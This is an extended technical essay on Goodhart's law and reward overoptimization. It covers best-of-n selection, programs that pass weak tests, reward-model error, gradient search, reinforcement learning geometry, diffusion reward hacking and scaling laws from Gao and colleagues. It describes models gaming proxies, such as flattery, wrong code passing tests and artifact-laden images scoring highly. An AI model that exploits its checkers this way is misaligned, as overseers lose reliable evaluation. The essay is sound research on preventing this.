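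The strong version arises if W instead has the power-law density 3/w⁴ for w ≥ 1. The relative likelihood of v is then 1/(u − v)⁴. At u = 2, a perfect candidate (v = 1) is 16 times as likely as a worthless one (v = 0), but at u = 100 it is only 1.04 times as likely, because an error of 100 is almost as common as an error of 99. The average V falls from 0.71 at u = 2 to 0.503 at u = 100. Best-of-n therefore gives the highest average V with about five candidates and loses nearly all of its gain by a thousand.

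Even then, the winner is no worse on average than a random draw, because best-of-n favors high values of U and, if V and W are independent, a candidate with a higher V tends to have a higher U. The essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* leaves the corresponding result for score thresholds as an exercise. In the power-law case, "harm" therefore means doing worse than a smaller pool would have done.

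For selection to do worse than chance, the error must depend on the true value. Suppose 99% of rocket designs are sound, with V = 0 and a standard normal error, and 1% are dangerous, with V = −10. The approval model is less accurate on dangerous designs, where its error is +20 or −20 with equal probability. The errors average zero for both kinds of design, so the model is unbiased in that sense. But one design in 200 is dangerous and scores 10, a score that sound designs essentially never reach. A pool of 1,000 has a 99.3% chance of containing at least one such design, in which case the company builds a dangerous rocket.

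The table gives the winner's average true value in each of these examples.

| True value V | Error W | n = 1 | n = 5 | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 0.00 | 0.82 | 2.29 | 3.44 |
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | Exponential | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | Power law | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 0, or −10 for 1% of designs | Larger for bad designs | −0.10 | −0.25 | −9.93 | −10.00 |

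El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that this last kind of failure can be arbitrarily bad. In their construction, the error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of V, but its tail is heavier where V is lower. As selection gets stricter, the average V of the selected candidates goes to minus infinity.

The tail of the true goal matters too. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if V and W both follow power laws and V has the heavier tail, the correlation among the top candidates approaches 1, so the proxy gets better as selection gets stricter. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* describes a case in which the two tails are equally heavy, and an extreme score is equally likely to come almost entirely from V or almost entirely from W. With normal tails, an extreme score usually comes from moderately large values of both.

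A proxy's correlation with the goal on ordinary cases, which people often check when choosing a proxy, is a poor guide to how hard they can select on it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that when the goal is bounded and the proxy's errors follow a power law, a correlation of 0.99 may be too low to justify selecting fewer than the top 14% of candidates. In another of their examples, where the goal also follows a power law, selection becomes harmful only at around the top one in four million.

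### What the pool contains

A selector can't choose an exploit that nobody has drawn. If each draw has probability p of being the exploit, all n draws miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so it appears in the pool with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each candidate has a one-in-a-million chance of being an exploit, the chance that the pool contains at least one is 0.1% with 1,000 candidates and 63% with 1,000,000. If exploits outscore everything else, these are also the chances that an exploit is chosen. The risk becomes serious when the number of candidates, n, approaches 1/p, where p is the chance that a single candidate is an exploit.

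This protection applies to one decision at a time. A chatbot that answers a million prompts by best-of-1,000 draws a billion responses. If the exploit is equally likely on every prompt, about 1,000 of the chatbot's answers will be exploits. That may be acceptable if the exploit is excessive flattery, but not if it is a command that deletes a customer's files.

The pool also limits good outcomes, since an excellent response with a probability of one in a million is just as unlikely to appear. Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues note in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) that best-of-n "does not actively explore". Their alternative adds random noise to a language model's internal activations, scores the resulting responses, and centers the next round of noise on whatever scored well. It reaches higher rewards than best-of-n for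 the same number of responses. But after the first round its candidates depend on the proxy, so the guarantee about the winner no longer holds.

### Code that passes weak tests

A programmer can have a language model write programs for a task until one passes a set of tests. The tests are a proxy with only two values, and the program that passes is a random draw from all the programs that would pass. Its chance of being correct is P(correct | pass) regardless of how many attempts it took, so more computing power cannot raise accuracy on that task above this level.

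In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this ceiling with two benchmarks of short programming tasks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Each benchmark adds many tests to an older one. The older tests served as the proxy, and a program counted as correct if it also passed the added tests. The study used at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+.

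Weaker models had lower ceilings because more of their passing programs were wrong. In many cases, a weaker model with unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study. Some of the wrong programs contained simple mistakes. In one task, a program had to return the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also converted each number to an integer, and it passed because the older tests contained only integers.

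Stroebl and colleagues also found that passing programs were more likely to be wrong when they came after many failed attempts. This happens because the easy tasks are soon finished and the hard ones remain. The model itself starts afresh on each attempt, with no memory of its failures. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, about 58% of the tasks were easy, and the model solved these on 87% of attempts. It solved the other 42% on only 13% of attempts. The tests accepted every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

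With these figures, 96% of passing programs are correct on easy tasks and 37% on hard ones, however many attempts came before. Across all tasks, 84% of the programs that pass on the first attempt are correct, compared with 58% on the second attempt and 42% on the third. Unlimited attempts raise overall accuracy from 56% to 72%.

If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the programmer should give up after two attempts, even if attempts are free. When Stroebl and colleagues assumed that a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number of attempts was at most five for each of the four models they tested. When the assumed harm was high enough, the best number was zero. The models are now old, and the best number would be different for newer ones, but any checker that accepts some wrong answers limits how many attempts are worth making.

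### Reward models as judges

A reward model gives a graded score, so its worst errors can be concentrated among the highest-scoring responses. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* bounds the average error on the responses that best-of-n selects. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the base policy's own responses. Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely, so the mean squared error on the selected responses is at most nε², and their average error is at most √n × ε. If scores run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, the average error can't exceed 0.1 with 100 candidates. With 10,000 candidates the bound is 1, the full range of the scale, so it guarantees nothing. The paper also constructs cases in which the loss grows at about this rate.

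The researchers generated 20,000 responses to each prompt and drew smaller pools from them. One test used Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, on GSM8K, a set of elementary-school math problems, with pools of 8,192 responses. Selecting answers with the smallest of four reward models (1.4 billion parameters) lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with no selection, while using the largest (7 billion) raised it by 13.1%. The base policy and pool size were the same, so the difference came from the reward model used as the proxy.

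The paper's own method limits how much more likely any response can become, and this limit does not loosen as n grows. With the smallest reward model, the method made little difference, gaining 0.9%. With the largest, it gained 12.4%, slightly less than best-of-n. Accepting that slightly smaller gain seems reasonable for a developer who doesn't know how good the reward model is.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied how to find the best n. In a synthetic test, they generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt with the small model Pythia-1.4B. They made the proxy equal to the gold score except among the highest proxy scores, where they reversed the relation. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5% of responses, from about n = 50 best-of-n did noticeably worse than a softer rule that sometimes picks a lower-scoring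 candidate. At its best strictness setting, the softer rule achieved a gold score about 10% higher.

A second experiment used proxies trained on preferences. An established reward model supplied the gold scores and labeled between 10,000 and 80,000 pairs of responses, in some cases with noise in 25% of the labels. Much smaller reward models trained on these pairs then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, the gold score rose with n and then fell. Where a proxy disagreed with the gold score throughout, it was best not to select at all.

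Khalaf and colleagues find the best n by collecting a sample of responses with both proxy and gold scores and calculating which n gives the highest average gold score. They don't have to run best-of-n at each size, because the curve v(q) determines the result for every n. But predicting the result of best-of-1,000 requires gold scores for responses in the top thousandth by proxy score, where data are scarcest.

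They also state a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, the average under best-of-n either moves in one direction or turns exactly once, but it can turn more often. Suppose V is 1 for responses ranked between the 50th and 99th percentiles and for the top one in 10,000, and 0 for all others. The average V is 0.49 with one candidate, 0.92 with five, 0.06 with 500 and almost 1 with 100,000. It turns twice because v(q) rises, falls and rises again. El-Mhamdi and Hoang saw a similar pattern in numerical calculations with log-normal errors, though they were cautious about its reliability. If v(q) has at most one peak and no dips, the average can't turn more than once. Without evidence that v(q) has this shape, a developer who sees quality fall can't be sure that it would keep falling, or that the first peak was the highest.

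### When earlier training has shaped the pool

Best-of-n with a small n looks safe when the base policy produces exploits so rarely that the pool is unlikely to contain one. But the base policy is often a chatbot that developers have already trained against a reward model. The result about the winner still holds, because its proof doesn't depend on where the base policy came from, but the earlier training may have changed both p and v(q). If it raised the probability of an exploit from one in a million to one in a thousand per response, the chance of finding the exploit in a pool of 1,000 rises from 0.1% to 63%.

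Earlier training can also make the proxy less informative about the remaining candidates. In the normal example, suppose training has halved the spread of true values, because most responses are now similarly good, but left the spread of errors unchanged. Each extra point of proxy score then raises the expected true value by only 0.2 points instead of 0.5, and the expected gain from best-of-1,000 over a random draw falls from 2.29 to 0.72. A developer would have to measure the reward model's error again, since the old value of ε was measured on responses from a different policy.

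The experiments provide little evidence about the size of these effects. Khalaf and colleagues used a base policy without preference training in their main test, and *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* compared several base policies without isolating the effect of their earlier training. Stroebl and colleagues suggest that models trained with feedback from imperfect checkers may learn to exploit the checkers' weaknesses, but they did not test this.

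The protection could disappear quickly. Suppose a company runs best-of-1,000 on many prompts, trains a new model to reproduce the winners exactly, and then runs best-of-1,000 on the new model. The result is the same as best-of-1,000,000 on the original model. An exploit that started at one in a million makes up 0.1% of the winners in the first round and 63% in the second, although no pool contained more than 1,000 candidates.

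## Local search and gradients that move the candidates

In local search, engineers alter the best design a little, score the altered versions, keep the best one and repeat. Unlike in best-of-n, each round's candidates depend on the scores from the round before. Local search can arrive at designs that a company's generator would almost never have produced, whereas training the generator to reproduce winning designs only makes existing designs more common.

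Suppose a design consists of 100 switches and the proxy counts how many are in the preferred position. Random sampling would take about 10³⁰ draws to get all 100 right. Local search can flip one random switch at a time and undo the flip if the score falls. Starting with 50 switches right, it gets all 100 right after about 450 flips on average.

If the proxy is a smooth function of numerical features, the search can follow its gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. Gradient ascent repeats the update

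xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η∇U(xₜ),

where x is the design and η sets the size of the step. *Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization* (2026) describes this as the most common approach when engineers have only a fixed record of past designs and their measured quality. They fit a model to the record, take a design from it and improve that design using the model alone. Repeated selection among small random changes moves in roughly the same direction, with more noise, if the changes are equally large in every direction.

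With best-of-n, a winner that scores u is as good on average as any other draw that scores u. This does not hold for local search. Suppose a rocket's true value is V = x₁, the reliability of its engines, but the approval model's score, U = x₁ + 3x₂, also depends on the gloss of the paint, x₂. Across the generator's designs, the two features are independent and normal with mean zero. The standard deviation is 1 for reliability and only 0.1 for gloss, so paint hardly affects the scores of sampled designs. About one design in 16,000 scores 4 or more, and those that score exactly 4 have an average true value of 3.67.

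The gradient is (1, 3) everywhere, so each step changes the paint three times as much as the engines. Starting from an average design, gradient ascent reaches a score of 4 at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 1.2, where V is 0.4. The paint is then 12 standard deviations glossier than average, and the generator would produce paint that glossy less than once in 10³² designs.

Sampling goes wrong when the proxy's error varies a lot among ordinary designs, but gradient ascent does so when the error has a steep slope, which depends on the units of measurement. If the engineers measured gloss in units a tenth as large, its coefficient would be 0.3 and its standard deviation 1. Gradient ascent from the same starting point would then reach a score of 4 with V at 3.67.

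### Garrabrant's question

In *How does gradient descent interact with Goodhart* (2019), Scott Garrabrant asked whether random sampling is a good model of optimization in general. He often pictured optimization as drawing random points until one scored well, and counted 2ⁿ draws as n bits. He doubted this picture fitted local search, and compared two procedures for designing a rocket.

In procedure A, an AI system optimizes designs for written specifications, and the company draws designs from the system until a person approves one. Procedure B is the same, except that the system also optimizes for approval as predicted by a very accurate model of that person. Human approval is the final check in both procedures, but in B the system has already optimized for it. Garrabrant wanted to save approval as a test set, meaning data that developers keep out of training so that they can check the result.

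His intuition was that approval is a good proxy for human value even among large numbers of sampled designs, but a bad one for designs found by local search. Part of his reason was adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that cause a neural network to make a mistake. For example, suppose an image consists of 150,528 numbers (224 × 224 pixels in three colors) and a score adds them up, each with a weight of +1 or −1. Randomly raising or lowering every number by ε typically changes the score by about 388ε, because most of the changes cancel. Using the gradient to choose whether to raise or lower each number increases the score by 150,528ε, about 388 times as much, even though no number changes by more than before.

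One reader shared Garrabrant's intuition but thought it came from local search being stronger. Sampling plans until a person approves one yields a plan that is barely approved, whereas local search yields one with very high approval. Another reader found procedure A unrealistic, since a company whose first few designs failed would correct the specifications instead of sampling more designs.

Garrabrant's proposed test removes the difference in strength. An experimenter chooses a true function V and a proxy U, samples many points, and makes a second group by applying local search on U to points sampled in the same way. The experimenter then compares the average true values of points from each group whose proxy scores fall in the same narrow, high band. In the paint example, the average true value at a proxy score of 4 is 3.67 for sampling and 0.4 for gradient ascent.

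### The experiment by Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen

Evan Hubinger and Peter Schmidt-Nielsen wrote code for this test during a workshop that Garrabrant also attended. Their true function was a neural network with three hidden layers of ten neurons each, which took ten numbers between 0 and 1 and returned one number between 0 and 1. Networks with random weights were so smooth that a proxy could learn them very easily, so the two researchers first trained theirs for 5,000 steps on 1,023 random data points to make it more irregular. The proxy was a network of the same design, trained for 1,000 steps on the true function's values at 50 random points.

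They then sampled a million points uniformly and applied 50 gradient steps on the proxy to each. They sorted the original and the optimized points into bands of proxy score with a radius of 0.01, compared the average true values within each band, and averaged the results over ten repeats of the whole procedure. The optimized points were fairly consistently worse than sampled points with the same proxy score.

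Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen confirmed that the bands were narrow enough, since the two groups' average proxy scores differed by no more than 0.01 within a band. As a second check, they replaced the gradient steps with best-of-100 sampling and found no difference from single random draws, as the rule about best-of-n winners predicts.

The result reversed when they trained the proxy to match the true function's gradients, rather than its values, at the sampled points. Optimized points were now better than sampled points with the same proxy score.

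The paint example suggests why. Fitting values at 50 points keeps the proxy's errors small at those points but does little to control the slopes of those errors, especially since a network of this design has 341 adjustable weights. Fitting gradients controls the slopes, but a slight error in slope can add up to a large error in value over a long distance. If the paint term were 0.3x₂ and gloss had a standard deviation of 10, sampled designs with a score of 4 would have an average V of only 0.4, while gradient ascent from an average design would reach that score with V at 3.67.

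Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen did not test this explanation. Their gradient-trained proxy was also trained on more information, because each of the 50 points supplied ten slopes instead of one value. A more accurate proxy should narrow the gap between the two groups, but that alone doesn't explain why the optimized points did better.

Ten pairs of small random functions are enough to show that the answer can differ even with the same optimizer. They don't show which answer is more common for human approval, where the errors come from people's blind spots rather than from a lack of data points. David Manheim had briefly tried something similar with random polynomials and couldn't draw any useful conclusions, though he admitted he might have given up too early.

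Engineers have since used the idea behind the reversal. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) builds on work by Hoang and colleagues, who train a model to match the true function's gradients because the search will follow the model's gradients. Matching gradients is harder for a goal like human approval, because people can say which of two designs they prefer but not how their approval would change with each of a thousand features.

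### Spikes, basins and trade-offs

In one reply to *How does gradient descent interact with Goodhart*, John Maxwell thought the answer depended almost entirely on the shapes of the true value V and the error W, where the proxy is U = V + W. If W has many narrow peaks with broad bases, gradient ascent will climb them from a long way off, while random draws rarely land near the top. But if the slopes of V and W are uncorrelated, the covariance between the slopes of U and V equals the variance of V's slope, which is positive, so following the proxy still tends to raise V.

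Maxwell expected the highest-scoring points found by gradient ascent to be better than the highest-scoring random ones. This doesn't contradict the experiment, which compared points with equal scores. In the paint example, V rises by 0.1 for every point of U, so gradient ascent to U = 100 would bring V to 10, far above anything sampling is likely to find.

The paint example assumes that the proxy behaves the same at any distance from ordinary designs. Maxwell warned that a learned proxy's errors are likely to be larger on inputs unlike its training data, so the top-scoring points could be far from that data and score well mainly because of error. *Locality-aware Surrogates for Gradient-based Black-box Optimization* (2025) addresses this problem in engineering design, where a model's inaccurate predictions can lead the search to poor candidates. Its method keeps querying the real system during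 the search, which requires that someone can measure the true goal, or something close to it, with reasonable effort.

Another reader expected local search to be much safer than sampling in procedure B. Water from a random place in the United States is far more likely to end up at the mouth of the Mississippi than in Death Valley because much more land drains into the river, even though Death Valley is lower. Working rockets are probably surrounded by many almost-working rockets that lead up to them, whereas a small change would ruin a design that spells out a persuasive message. Suppose one random design in a billion is a working rocket and one in a million is a persuasive message, but 30% of all starting points lead uphill to a rocket and 1% to a message. Sampling would then find a thousand messages for every rocket, while gradient ascent would find 30 rockets for every message.

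Ordinary training offers some support for this view. Vanessa Kosoy considered the special case where the proxy is a network's error on its training data and the true goal is a low error on new data. Large networks can fit their training data in many ways that would fail on new data, but gradient descent usually finds a fit that works on both. Kosoy pointed to a proof that, in a simplified three-layer case, the network learns a smoother function than others it could represent. Adversarial examples count against the view, because small steps can lead from almost any ordinary image to a mistake, even if that mistake is fragile.

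One commenter doubted that the danger was a property of gradient descent, since one can construct problems where it is dangerous and others where it is safe. For example, it might be dangerous where most solutions are safe but have slopes that lead up to unsafe ones. This seems right, and it means that we can learn little about one proxy from evidence about another unless their errors have similar shapes.

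In a further reply, one respondent argued that random errors are the wrong thing to study. The respondent claimed that if the proxy is the goal plus an unrelated error, the candidate with the highest score is still the best bet. (That is true of normal errors but not of power-law errors.) They thought that in practice a proxy is one part of a network of causes and effects, and the harm comes from trade-offs with the other parts. In an old story, Soviet factories judged by the number of nails they made produced huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The number of nails contributes to their total economic value, but so do size and strength, which the factories sacrificed.

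In that account, Goodhart's law takes effect only once the easy improvements have run out. A search that starts from random settings can often raise the proxy without making anything else worse. Most real organizations have already made these improvements, so raising one output further means lowering another.

Neth's example of happiness x and beauty y, with limited resources and x alone as the proxy, shows both stages. Starting from (2, 2), gradient ascent on the proxy raises x to 4 without changing y, and the true goal V rises from 4 to 6. At (4, 2) the resources run out, so the search can raise x further only by reducing y. As x rises from 4 to 4.25, y falls from 2 to 0 and V falls from 6 to 4.25. The last ninth of the increase in x therefore reverses most of the gain in V, even though the proxy has no random error.

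### Following the proxy until it hits a wall

Jacek Karwowski and colleagues generalize this picture in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They consider a policy acting in a world with finitely many states and actions, and describe it by a list η of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The policy's expected total reward is then a weighted sum,

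J(π) = η · R,

where R lists the reward for each action in each state. All possible policies together form a solid with flat faces, whose corners are policies that never act at random. A reward function corresponds to a direction through this solid, and improving the policy means moving in that direction.

Steepest ascent on the proxy starts inside the solid and moves straight in the proxy's direction. The true reward also rises if the angle between its direction and the proxy's is less than 90°. When the path reaches a face, it turns and follows the face in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Moving in that direction may lower the true reward.

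For example, the proxy and the true reward might point in directions 60° apart on a plane. Each unit of movement through the interior then raises the proxy by 1 and the true reward by 0.5. If the path meets a wall whose perpendicular lies halfway between the two directions, 30° from each, each unit of movement along the wall raises the proxy by 0.5 and lowers the true reward by the same amount. A wall can turn the path against the true reward only if the angle between its perpendicular and the proxy's direction is smaller than the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy's gain per unit of movement never increases along the path. The perpendiculars of later walls are therefore closer and closer to the proxy's direction, and the risk of a harmful turn grows as optimization continues.

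They define optimization pressure through the randomness left in the policy. One of their two training methods adds a bonus of α times the policy's entropy, a measure of randomness, to the reward. The other chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where Q is the highest total reward attainable after that action. In both cases the pressure is

λ = e^(−α),

which approaches 0 for a completely random policy and 1 for one that is optimal for the proxy. This measure is convenient for graphs, but it depends on the scale of the reward. If every reward doubles, the policy that had a pressure of 0.90 now has a pressure of 0.81.

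Karwowski and colleagues tested small grid worlds, worlds with random transitions and worlds shaped like trees. In each one, they drew a true reward and a second random reward, then blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. In 19.3% of the 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization pressure increased. The falls were larger for proxies further from the true reward and for agents that gave more weight to future rewards. The number of states made no significant difference to the size of the falls.

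The 19.3% figure depends on the mixture of proxies, and designers do not make mistakes by blending in random rewards, so it does not estimate how often real reward functions fail. The experiments also calculated a separate policy for each level of pressure instead of improving one policy step by step. This sequence only approximates steepest ascent, so the geometry is better established than its application to any particular training algorithm.

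A search that follows a path can stop partway. Karwowski and colleagues prove that a designer who knows the angle between proxy and true reward is at most θ should stop once the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times its rate in the interior. For θ = 30°, this means stopping when the rate has halved. Beyond the stopping point, at least one true reward that the designer has not ruled out would start to fall. The rule prevented every fall in their experiments, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type of world, which is a large loss. A designer who underestimates θ also loses the guarantee.

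### Reward gradients in image generation

Image generators offer a test of gradient-following on a realistic scale. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains. Developers often fine-tune such a model to score well on a reward model that predicts human ratings. Because the reward model is a neural network, they can use backpropagation to calculate how each pixel affects the score and trace that effect back through the generator to its weights. This changes the generator's weights instead of a single image, so an exploit can spread to nearly everything the generator produces.

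Tracing the effect through every step takes a lot of memory. *ImageReFL* (2025) explains that a widely used method, ReFL, backpropagates through only one step, typically chosen from the last ten of 40. Another method, DRaFT, can backpropagate through the last few steps. The main alternative, DDPO, is a policy gradient method that uses only the scores of sampled images.

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier researchers who suspected that ReFL and DRaFT find exploits more easily because they have access to the reward's gradient. Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee (2025) note in *ReDiF* that backpropagation and policy gradients estimate the same average gradient when they use the same random denoising process. The estimates differ in how noisy they are and in what each sample requires. If backpropagation does make exploits easier to find,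 the reason must therefore be something like its greater precision and speed, or the practice of cutting it off after the last few steps.

*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared the approaches using Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator. The proxy was the score from a model that predicts how people will rate an image's attractiveness. As ReFL and DRaFT raised this score, the images matched their prompts much less well and became much less varied. DDPO did not reach comparable scores, and its images also lost variety quickly.

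In a second experiment, Kang and colleagues limited how often each method could query the attractiveness score. PPO, a policy gradient method, trained directly on the scores it obtained. SEIKO, which backpropagates through the reward, and their own method, SQDF, each trained a model of the score and followed that model's gradient. All of them had a KL penalty for moving away from the original generator. The table gives averages over three runs. ImageReward measures how well images match their prompts according to human preferences. The two versions of SEIKO and SQDF differ in how they handle uncertainty in the learned model.

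| Method | Follows a reward gradient | Attractiveness (proxy) | ImageReward | Diversity (DreamSim) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | No | 6.63 | −1.35 | 0.44 |
| SEIKO-Bootstrap | Yes | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.24 |
| SEIKO-UCB | Yes | 7.49 | −1.08 | 0.32 |
| SQDF-Bootstrap | Yes | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.53 |
| SQDF-UCB | Yes | 7.87 | 1.10 | 0.54 |

SEIKO reached higher proxy scores than PPO with less variety, but both did about equally badly on ImageReward, with wide variation across each method's three runs. SQDF had the highest proxy scores and also did best on both other measures. Like SEIKO, it follows the reward's gradient, but it estimates the finished image from each partly denoised one in a single jump, gives less weight to early steps and reuses earlier samples. Without the lower weight on early steps, prompt matching and variety dropped significantly. These results come from SQDF's developers,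 but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that following the gradient is harmful in itself.

Backpropagation does not always cause visible damage. In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026), the backpropagation method ReFL raised the target score of a larger generator, SDXL, from 27.41 to 29.45 on one set of prompts. Scores from two reward models not used in training also rose, with ImageReward going from 0.619 to 0.705. The paper's own method raised all three scores further, with ImageReward reaching 0.719. On the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, however, two other backpropagation methods raised the target score while the other scores fell. Agreement among reward models is only moderate evidence of real quality, since they may share the same errors.

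Policy gradient methods fail in similar ways. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* found that, across a wide range of rewards, reinforcement learning led to unrealistic images full of artifacts that still scored highly. Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues (2026), in *iADD*, found that DDPO's images became more cartoonish and oversaturated as the reward increased. They also trained a generator of furnished rooms with a reward for placing a TV stand facing a bed. Under DDPO, the rate of furniture collisions rose from 53.9% to 63.4%. The reward did not cover collisions, so this trade-off resembles the one the nail factories made.

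None of these studies fully carries out Garrabrant's test on backpropagation and policy gradients. Kang and colleagues compared prompt matching and variety at equal proxy scores, but DDPO never reached the scores at which the images from ReFL and DRaFT were worst. At those scores, the damage could come from following the gradient or from optimizing harder.

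## The same proxy under best-of-n, reinforcement learning and direct preference training

To compare optimizers fairly, researchers need to use the same proxy for all of them and measure the true goal as optimization continues. They have come closest to this with language models. A developer who has collected pairs of responses and recorded which one people preferred in each pair can use this data in several ways.

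One way to use preference pairs is to train a reward model on them and then choose responses by best-of-n, without changing the language model. In reinforcement learning, the language model also writes responses and the reward model scores them, but training then changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The next responses come from the updated model.

Direct preference methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on preference pairs. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). In its usual offline form, the model generates no responses during training. In an online version, the current model generates new pairs of responses and a judge picks the better one in each pair.

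| Method | Source of responses | What judges them | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | The base policy | A reward model scores all n | Nothing |
| Reinforcement learning | The current policy | A reward model scores each one | The policy's weights |
| Offline DPO | A fixed set of pairs | Preferences recorded before training | The policy's weights |
| Online DPO | The current policy | A judge compares two responses | The policy's weights |

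### The two training rules

Let π_θ(y|x) be the probability that a model with weights θ gives response y to prompt x. Reinforcement learning tries to raise the average proxy score, which is the sum of π_θ(y|x) U(x, y) over all responses. Nobody can compute this sum, but a sample is enough to estimate its slope, because the slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm. After sampling a response y, the policy-gradient update is

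θ ← θ + η [U(x, y) − b] ∇ ln π_θ(y|x).

Here η is the step size, and ∇ ln π_θ(y|x) is the direction in which to change the weights to make y more likely. The baseline b is usually an average score for the prompt. Responses that score above b become more likely and those below it become less likely. Subtracting b makes the update less noisy without changing its average. The update uses the reward model's score but not its gradient.

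Developers often add a KL penalty by replacing U(x, y) with U(x, y) − λ ln[π_θ(y|x)/π₀(y|x)], where π₀ is the policy before training and λ sets the strength of the penalty. PPO also limits how far the policy can move from a recent version of itself.

DPO starts from the same penalized objective, whose ideal policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(U/λ) and rescales the results. One can't sample from this ideal policy directly because, as Kanai and colleagues note, the rescaling constant is hard to estimate. DPO avoids the constant by solving for the reward instead:

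U(x, y) = λ ln[π\*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + c(x),

where π\* is the ideal policy and c(x) is the same for every response to the prompt. The standard model of preferences, known as Bradley–Terry, assumes that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(U(x, y₁) − U(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The constant cancels in the subtraction. One can therefore put the trained policy in place of π\* and train it to predict the recorded preferences. For a pair in which people preferred y⁺ to y⁻, the DPO loss is

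L = −ln σ(λ ln[π_θ(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − λ ln[π_θ(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)]).

The expression inside σ is the margin. It starts at zero, where the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. With λ = 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred response and halving that of the rejected one raises the margin to 0.14 and lowers the loss to 0.63. A smaller λ requires a larger change in the policy for the same margin, so λ sets a loose KL budget. (Most papers call it β.)

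DPO therefore does have a proxy, the implicit reward λ ln[π_θ(y|x)/π₀(y|x)], and the language model serves as its own reward model. *Foundations of Large Language Models*, a 2025 textbook, notes that DPO is attractive in practice because learning a separate reward model makes training much more complex, and a poor one can greatly affect the result.

### Best-of-n against reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues conducted the founding study of overoptimization in language models. Measuring the true goal with human judges would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. Its scores served as the gold score, and it also labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as the better one. They trained the proxies, reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. In the main experiments, they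 then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, with best-of-n up to n = 60,000 and with PPO.

With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and R is the gain in gold score, these formulas fitted the results:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β differ between the methods and depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the derivative of the gold score is α − 2βd, so the score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the derivative is α − β ln d − β, so the score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals βd.

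The worked example in the table uses invented constants, with α = 0.6 and β = 0.12 for best-of-n and α = 0.3 and β = 0.1 for reinforcement learning. Gold scores are in standard deviations.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | 2.5 | 7.4 |
| KL at the peak (nats) | 6.25 | 54.6 |
| Gold score at the peak | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Gold score at a KL of 6.25 nats | 0.75 | 0.52 |
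| KL at which the whole gain is lost (nats) | 25 | 403 |

Best-of-n peaks at about 1,400 samples. The formulas also imply different rates of decline. Whatever the constants are, at twice the peak value of d, best-of-n has lost its whole gain, while reinforcement learning still has 61% of its peak gain. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

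The position of the peak in reinforcement learning is very sensitive to β. In the example, reducing β by 10% moves the peak from 54.6 to 106 nats, while the same reduction moves the best-of-n peak from 6.25 to 7.7 nats. A developer who estimates the constants from the early part of a training run could therefore misjudge when to stop by a wide margin.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to produce the same gain or the same harm. Each of its steps starts from the policy the previous step produced, and KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against comparing methods by KL. The two methods looked more alike at equal proxy scores, but reinforcement learning at first needed a higher proxy score to reach the same gold score, and later reached a higher peak gold score.

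This result counts against the idea that reinforcement learning is simply the more dangerous optimizer. Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further, but much of that movement seems to have little effect on either score. In this experiment, the danger was better predicted by the proxy score than by how far the policy moved, though the prediction was not exact.

### What changed the peak and what did not

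Larger reward models gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. For reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on reward model size, and β fell smoothly as size increased. More preference data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

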